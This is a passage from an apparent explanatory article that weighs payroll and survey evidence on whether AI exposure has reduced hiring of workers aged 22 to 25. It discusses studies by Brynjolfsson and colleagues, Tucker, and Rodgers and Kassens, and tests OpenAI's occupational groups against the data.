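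Massenkoff and McCrory measured hiring directly by following people aged 22 to 25 from month to month and counting how many started a new job. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which these young people start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, relative to unexposed occupations. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. The result is only just statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. The young people who weren't hired might have stayed in their old jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to school.

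In July, Fortune (2026) reported that McCrory still saw no divergence in the employment data but noted weaker hiring of young workers in exposed roles.

### What payroll data show about young workers

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It measured exposure with the 2023 beta scores, which come from the same source as OpenAI's measure, and used them to rank occupations and divide them into five equal groups.

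Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the sample as a whole grew by about 6%.

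The decline comes from less hiring, not more people leaving. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed ones. Base pay barely differed with exposure, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. Unemployment by last occupation would mostly not show a drop in hiring like this. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results every month.

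Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence that AI is responsible for the declines. The declines are largest in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, with no similar pattern where people use it mainly for assistance. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have also fared worst in the states where people use Claude most. The results change little when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations, or adjust for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates.

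But the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give several reasons for doubt, the main one being education. In the sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree cuts that to 9 points. The 9-point figure is closer to AI's effect if young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at tasks that use the knowledge colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

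Another reason is that the exposed occupations were already declining relative to the least exposed ones before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and then lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain, which had disappeared by November 2022. The other 17 left the exposed occupations in a worse relative position than before the pandemic, so the reversal of the pandemic gain can't explain the whole decline.

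Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and the margin of error on the 2-point estimate includes zero. Both sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, which may be partly due to changes in how the government weights its survey. The ADP sample also includes only firms that stayed in it throughout, so it can't show whether young people found similar work at new companies.

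Government payroll records show the same trend as the ADP data. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link employers to their employees. The records don't include occupations, so the paper compares combinations of industry and state. After statistical adjustment, employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. Tucker found that this was mainly because employers hired fewer people. Changes in interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, but they don't seem to explain why hiring fell so quickly in the most exposed combinations.

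*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, a study by Rodgers and Kassens that the St. Louis Fed published in June, compares several possible causes of young people's difficulties, including weaker demand for workers in general and the decline in manufacturing. It attributes about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. CIO Dive explains that the study measures how many job postings ask for skills such as machine learning, and doesn't show whether the employers are automating anything. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of the rise AI automation caused.

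### What this evidence means for the four groups

None of these studies uses OpenAI's four groups, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 update includes three occupations whose groups Axios reported. The table shows how employment has changed in the ADP sample since ChatGPT's release.

| Occupation | Group, according to Axios | Ages 22 to 25 | Older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Higher automation risk | Noticeable decline | Decline at ages 26 to 30, growth above that |
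| Software developers | Grow with AI | Large decline | Modest declines among the next-youngest, growth among the rest |
| Home health aides | Less immediate change | Growth | Less growth than among the youngest |

Home health aides fit the framework well. Customer service representatives and software developers are harder to reconcile with it. They belong to groups with opposite predictions, but employment in both has followed nearly the same pattern, falling among the youngest workers and growing among the more experienced. So far, exposure and age describe what has happened to these two occupations better than OpenAI's distinction between them.

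This compares only two occupations in one sample, and it may be too early to see the effects of demand, which OpenAI estimates over two to three years. Demand for software could still grow enough to bring back junior hiring. But the framework has no measure of experience, so if an occupation gained ten senior developers and lost ten junior positions, it would count as unchanged. Employers could also stop hiring beginners even while an occupation grows.

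The latest figures also show that exposure doesn't explain everything. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4% over the past year, but it also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. Employment of men the same age fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and grew by 1.1% in the least exposed.

OpenAI could run a much better test by applying its four groups to the ADP data or to the household survey's records of new jobs, separately for each age group. If its judgments about necessity and demand are useful, hiring should hold up better in the growth group than in equally exposed occupations with a higher automation risk.
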